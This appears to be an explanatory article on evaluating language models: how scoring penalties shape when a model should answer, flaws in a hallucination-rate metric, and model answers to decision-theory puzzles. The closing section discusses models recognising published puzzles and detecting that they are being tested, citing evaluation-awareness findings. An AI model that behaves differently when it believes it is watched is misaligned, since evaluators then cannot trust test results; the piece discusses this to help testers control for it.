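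A test's scoring rule can itself define what counts as rational. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining to answer earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p gains p − c(1 − p) on average by answering, so it should answer whenever

p > c/(1 + c).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always guess. If the penalty equals the reward for a right answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. If the penalty is three times the reward, it should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

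The main index of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, adds as much for a right answer as it subtracts for a wrong one. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it didn't get right.

The rate leaves out every guess that turned out to be right, so a model with a high rate does not necessarily guess irrationally often. The table shows the results for 100 questions if a model has the same confidence in each answer and that confidence is accurate.

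| Confidence | What the model does | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Answers all | 30 | 70 | −40 | 100% |
| 30% | Declines all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | Answers all | 60 | 40 | 20 | 100% |
| 60% | Declines all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Answering is a mistake at 30% confidence and the right choice at 60%, but the hallucination rate is 100% in both cases. To judge whether a model guesses rationally, an evaluator needs to know how often the model's low-confidence answers are right.

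The penalty can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 60%, so it gets 0.6 × 60 = 36 wrong, for a net score of 4. Another answers only 10 correctly but has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gets 0.04 × 90 = 3.6 wrong and scores 6.4. The penalty puts the second model slightly ahead, though it would be far behind if wrong answers weren't penalized.

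Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a milder real case. On factual questions, this model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net accuracy was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. The newer model is therefore better when scored by the number of right answers, but about equal to Mythos 5 when scored by net accuracy.

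These figures don't show which rule a model is following, but an evaluator could find out by asking for the model's confidence in each answer, then announcing different penalties. A model that maximises the announced score should answer everything when the penalty c is 0 and become more selective as c rises. A model that answers the same questions whatever the penalty is following some other rule, perhaps one it learned from graders who gave no credit for declining.

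### How the tests can mislead

A model may recognise a published puzzle. In one transcript in Anthropic's report, Mythos 5 faced the version of the blackmail problem with a $100 million demand. It reasoned that refusing was right, then identified the puzzle as coming from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and noted that the "expected answer" was no. Its refusal might reflect its own decision rule or its memory of the paper. Testers can control for this by writing new stories with the same structure, and by changing the numbers so that the published answer becomes wrong, such as by lowering the accuracy of Newcomb's predictor to 50%.

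Changing the numbers in a test problem helps only if the evaluator states all the relevant ones. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal check of seven models in early 2026, since superseded. All seven one-boxed in Newcomb's problem, but DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing when the prize in the opaque box fell from $1,000,000 to $1,001. DeepSeek's switch fits EDT as well as CDT, because it had assumed a 99% accurate predictor, which makes one-boxing worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. With the smaller prize, EDT favours one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.95%. Grok calculated nearly the same figures as DeepSeek and still one-boxed, which fits neither CDT nor EDT at that accuracy.

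The same check included the smoking lesion problem, and every model that answered chose to smoke. Together with one-boxing, this suggests that the models fit FDT, but many defenders of EDT argue that EDT also permits smoking in realistic versions of the problem. The termite letter distinguishes the two theories better, because their supporters agree on what each theory recommends there.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the numbers. After its training, Kimi K2.6 answered that cooperating in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational 18 times out of 20. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour cooperating in that game, recommends irrational behaviour there, none of its 20 answers was yes. In the study by Kundu and colleagues, some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the score as a measure of difference instead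 of similarity. An evaluator should therefore use many wordings and report the results for each. If the answer changes with the wording, the evaluator should conclude that the model has no stable notion of rationality for that problem.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. A puzzle about predictors and boxes is especially easy to recognise as a test. As a control, researchers can build the same choice into ordinary work, for example by having an agent share a limited computing budget with another instance of itself. They can also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did in its wider safety tests of Mythos 5, and see whether the choice changes.
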